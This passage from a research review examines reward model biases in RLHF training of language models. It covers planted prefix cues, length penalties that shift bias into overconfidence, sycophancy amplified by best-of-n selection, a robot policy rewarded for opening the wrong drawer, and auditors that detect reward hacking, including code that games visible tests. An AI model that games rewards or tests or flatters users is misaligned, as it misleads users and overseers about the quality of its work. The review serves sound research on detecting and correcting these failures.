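| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |

The ordinary model lost 11.4 points. In 42 per cent of test pairs, only one response has the prefix, and it is equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one. A model that always followed the prefix in those pairs and judged the rest as accurately as before would score about 62 per cent. The ordinary model scored less than that, so the prefix probably also made it learn less about the content. The contrastive model lost 8.9 points, which suggests that a contrastive loss offers only slight protection against a planted cue.

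CausalRM lost only 1.7 points, and the edits to the final answer show that it had not become insensitive to everything. InfoRM illustrates that risk, since it was fairly robust to the prefix but its reward moved in the right direction after fewer than a third of the edits. The wrong-to-right edits are particularly informative, because a model that only checked whether the final answer matched the working would have lowered its score.

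The reason CausalRM resists the prefix is less clear. In training, the prefix appeared only on the preferred response in 64 per cent of pairs and only on the rejected one in 4 per cent, so a model that minimised only the preference loss would use it. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy with the prefix from 70.6 to 67.3 per cent, and removing both KL terms lowered it to 46.0 per cent. The KL terms limit the information in each part, which may stop the network from fitting the prefix fully, but this limit does not itself favour content over a prefix.

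CausalRM also did better on mathematics problems from new sources, with an average accuracy of 85.6 per cent against 83.0 for the ordinary model. Its average reward hardly changed with the length of correct solutions. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.12 for ODIN, which separates length from quality with two reward heads, and 0.09 for a penalty aimed specifically at length. This test compares different solutions instead of rewriting the same one, so it measures the association between reward and length, not the effect of padding.

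### How a correction creates new errors

A language model that writes counterfactual pairs can introduce new correlations. In the global warming example, the version with damaged clarity is also shorter and less complete, because it leaves out the sentence on how greenhouse gases trap heat and an example about cleared forests. If damaged answers are often shorter and improved ones longer, the reward model learns from the causal pairs to favour length. To prevent this, Crome also puts these pairs under unrelated questions and labels them as ties, but the model could still prefer longer answers when they are relevant.

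Developers may also declare an attribute irrelevant when it matters. Ye and colleagues penalise correlation between the reward and a set of features that includes GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity. A reward with no correlation with helpfulness would be useless for most purposes, so the method depends on the penalty being too weak to remove that correlation. RRM similarly assumes that rejected responses are acceptable answers to their own prompts. When a prompt asks for help with a crime, a refusal borrowed from another prompt could be the best response available, but RRM labels it worse than an answer that complies. With RRM, accuracy on safety rose in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, but in Crome's tests it rose for one type of reward model and fell from 77.5 to 74.7 per cent for another.

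Crome's attribute lists depend on the question, which avoids some of these mistakes. Format counts as causal in the global warming example because the user asked for a table. Training against a fixed list of shortcuts that included formatting would have penalised the reward model for giving a lower score to an answer without the table.

A penalty can overcorrect even for a correctly identified feature. Suppose quality $q$ and length $s$ both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, because thorough answers tend to be longer. The correct reward is $q$, but a penalty that forced the reward's correlation with length to zero would favour $q - 0.3s$, which scores a long answer below an equally good short one. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised longer correct solutions in this way.

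RRM's training data show how overshoot can arise without an explicit penalty. In the original data, about 60 per cent of the preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones, but after augmentation the preferred responses were shorter on average. The filter is a likely cause, because it keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong. A model that favours length makes most of its mistakes when a short relevant response is paired with a long borrowed one. A test made up only of reversed pairs, in which the shorter response is better, would not reveal the resulting bias, because a reward that penalises length does well on those pairs.

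## What optimising a policy against the reward reveals

Training a policy against a reward makes any property that raises the score more common. Researchers can compare the policy's outputs before and after training to see what changed, without the list of suspected features that tests with reversed pairs or rewritten answers require.

A change in ChatGPT's outputs led OpenAI to one unlisted feature by accident. In November 2025, its researchers found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. The researchers then compared reward scores for training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with scores for outputs from the same tasks that did not. The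 reward meant to encourage the nerdy style favoured outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI does not say how it computed this reward, so the case is not specific to embeddings.

Optimisation also moves the policy away from the data developers used to check the reward, as happened with Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses this for a reward computed from an embedding. In its idealised case, the true reward depends only on some directions in the embedding, and the learned reward's errors all lie in the other directions. Those errors do little harm until the policy produces responses that differ from ordinary ones in those other directions.

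### Best-of-n and full training

The usual training objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If training reaches the optimum, the new policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 1 per cent of the starting policy's answers contain a stock phrase that adds two points to the score, and that answers with and without the phrase otherwise score alike. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the phrase grow by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, and the share of answers containing it rises to 36 per cent. With $\beta = 0.25$, the share rises to 97 per cent.

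Best-of-n selection can only choose among answers that the starting policy already gives. The phrase appears in 47 per cent of sets of 64 answers, so best-of-64 can return it at most 47 per cent of the time. If only one answer in 10,000 has the phrase, the limit is below 1 per cent. Full training can reinforce a rare behaviour over many updates, but a bad result may come from the training algorithm instead of the reward. Best-of-n avoids this ambiguity and takes less compute, so it is a good first test.

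*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that both methods favour behaviour that is overrepresented among the starting policy's high-scoring answers. Under weak optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of that change.

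One experiment tested for sycophancy using questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, it compared 64 generated answers that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the mistake. Reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

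Even a small flaw in the reward can harm a policy trained on it. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) trained policies on a reward that was 80 per cent for following instructions and 20 per cent for hedging words. The policies hedged excessively and became less accurate. When hedging made up 10 per cent of the reward, performance still fell, though less obviously. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed.

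### A failure that grows along with success

A policy can get better at its task while also developing a new fault. *CriticHack* trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that judges success from camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and hardly changed the rate of opening the wrong drawer.

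Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, with an AUROC of 0.85 for separating successes from failures. Most failures were easy to recognise because they made little progress and scored low. But the AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54. Wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.61 on average, close to the 0.64 for successes and far above the overall average of 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts. On a real robot arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, compared with 8.3 per cent for the starting policy.

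The researchers turned this explanation into a check that needs no training. They label a sample of the starting policy's attempts and test whether a given kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It uses 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. However, someone has to name the failure first, so the check cannot find a fault nobody has thought of.

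### Penalising length

*Reward Bias Substitution*, published in May 2026, studies what happens when developers remove one known bias from a reward and then optimise a policy against the result. In its main experiment, the researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a Skywork reward model, with four runs for each value of $\lambda$. They then asked each policy factual questions from a set called TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right.

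| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence for separating right answers from wrong ones | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |

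The strongest length penalty made responses shorter, but also more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another. They argue that hedging takes extra words and already scores lower with reward models, so a length penalty makes it even less rewarding.

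The experiment is better evidence that the penalty did harm than that confidence was the cause. Stated confidence rose only slightly, and the researchers measured it on TriviaQA, not in the responses that earned the reward. They did not test whether the reward model scored the trained policies' responses higher for sounding confident, or whether the policies refused more questions. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 29 to 52 per cent at $\lambda = 8$. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

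### Why a second bias can grow

A second bias can grow even if the correction leaves its weight in the reward unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this in an idealised case where the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$, and the features of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Optimisation then shifts the average features by

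$$\Delta = \frac{\Sigma w}{\beta}$$

Let $\beta = 1$, and let length and confidence each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1. Suppose hedged answers tend to be longer, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Optimisation then raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a developer removes the weight on length, confidence rises by 1 instead, because the reward for length no longer counteracts it. If the correlation is +0.5, removing the weight on length reduces the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

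Length can also correlate with quality. If its correlation with completeness is 0.3, removing the weight on length lowers the average completeness of the optimised answers by 0.3.

Correlations between features are hard to guess in practice. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. But the researchers found no reliable link between the length of the original response and whether the model sided with the person in a separate verdict on who was at fault.

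### Testing a correction

In the idealised case, the reward and the test data can stay the same while the starting policy's correlations change. The researchers use this to prove that no score computed only on fixed test data can tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes useful information. This holds even if the test includes the true reward of every response. They instead compare a policy optimised before the correction with one optimised after it:

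| Change in true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The last column counts any change, so a length correction that also happened to reduce sycophancy would be a contaminated success.

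They also used best-of-64 selection to retest two published length corrections on five reward models. One was the erasure method of Fein and colleagues. The other fits a curve to reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, subtracting the curve reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

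For example, suppose essay questions get 400-word answers that score 6 and factual questions get 50-word answers that score 2, but length doesn't affect the score among answers to the same question. A line fitted to all the answers attributes the whole four-point gap to length. Subtracting the fitted length effect then lowers an essay's score by about 1.1 points for every extra 100 words.

The curve method also had mixed effects on the selected answers. Its length-adjusted win rate against answers chosen with the original reward ranged from 48.2 to 51.2 per cent. For the AllenAI reward model, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. Erasure won more than half of the AlpacaEval comparisons for four reward models but only 46.2 per cent for the AllenAI model. The researchers did not measure confidence or sycophancy in these tests, so the losses could come from overcorrection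 or substitution.

A survey of 30 published works on correcting reward biases found that none had reported enough to confirm a successful correction. It recommends testing a new correction through best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, along with true quality and the spread of the reward scores. If quality falls, they should try the correction at partial strength. An improvement would mean that the full correction was too strong, while no improvement at any strength would suggest that the correction removes useful information. A good result only covers the features that the developers measured.

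### Signs of exploitation in the embedding

A high score does not show whether a response is good or exploits the reward model, but the embedding may help distinguish the two. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find high-scoring responses, including bad ones. At the same time, they trained a classifier, the Auditor, to recognise the bad ones from the reward model's embeddings.

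For each prompt, they defined a preference direction from the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, $h_c$ and $h_r$:

$$u = \frac{h_c - h_r}{\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert}$$

They then measured how closely the step from $h_r$ to a new response's embedding followed this direction. Among responses with a reward above 0.85, the numbers of genuine and exploitative responses were as follows:

| Task | Genuine | Exploitative |
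|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 |
| Length | 10 | 109 |
| Code (gaming visible tests) | 2 | 303 |

The exploitative and genuine responses had similar rewards, but the exploitative ones followed the preference direction less closely. This is possible because a linear head ignores differences at right angles to its weights. For code, however, two genuine responses are too few to show a separation.

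The preference direction is also a weak detector by itself. Its AUROC was 0.64, which fell to 0.43 when Beigi and colleagues picked test responses that reversed the usual pattern. The Auditor, a nonlinear network that uses the whole embedding, scored 0.82 and 0.79 respectively. Some of its success may come from recognising where a response came from, because the genuine examples were taken from the original preference data and the exploitative ones from the trained policy.

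The Auditor was still useful in training. Beigi and colleagues reduced the reward for responses it judged exploitative, which lowered a Llama 3.1 policy's sycophancy rate from 67.6 to 36.4 per cent and barely changed its helpfulness score, from 79.2 to 78.6. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits lowered the sycophancy rate only to 43.1 per cent.

The separation probably would not hold for very different exploits. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect length exploits, and one trained on length could detect sycophancy, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and code exploits was not far above chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62. The Auditor also stays fixed during the final training, so a policy could learn to exploit its errors, as Tien and colleagues suspected had happened with their own fixed classifier.

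### Cost, algorithms and judges

Optimisation tests can require a lot of computation. The method of Beigi and colleagues took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. The result also depends on the training algorithm. In a restricted version of the drawer experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed options, training with a different algorithm lowered the success rate instead of raising it. A policy that behaves well may not have found the flaw, as Nath and colleagues suspected of theirs.

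These tests also need a trusted measure of quality, because the reward can rise whether behaviour improves or worsens. For some tasks, a simulator or a list of correct answers can provide one. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a diagnostic for reward hacking in best-of-n selection, but treats it as an audit that still requires independent ground truth.

Researchers often use another model to judge open-ended answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who optimised policies against one reward model and scored them with a separate reference model. The gap between the two scores measures how far the policy exploits flaws that only the first model has. If both models favour long answers, both scores rise as the answers get longer, and the gap can stay small.
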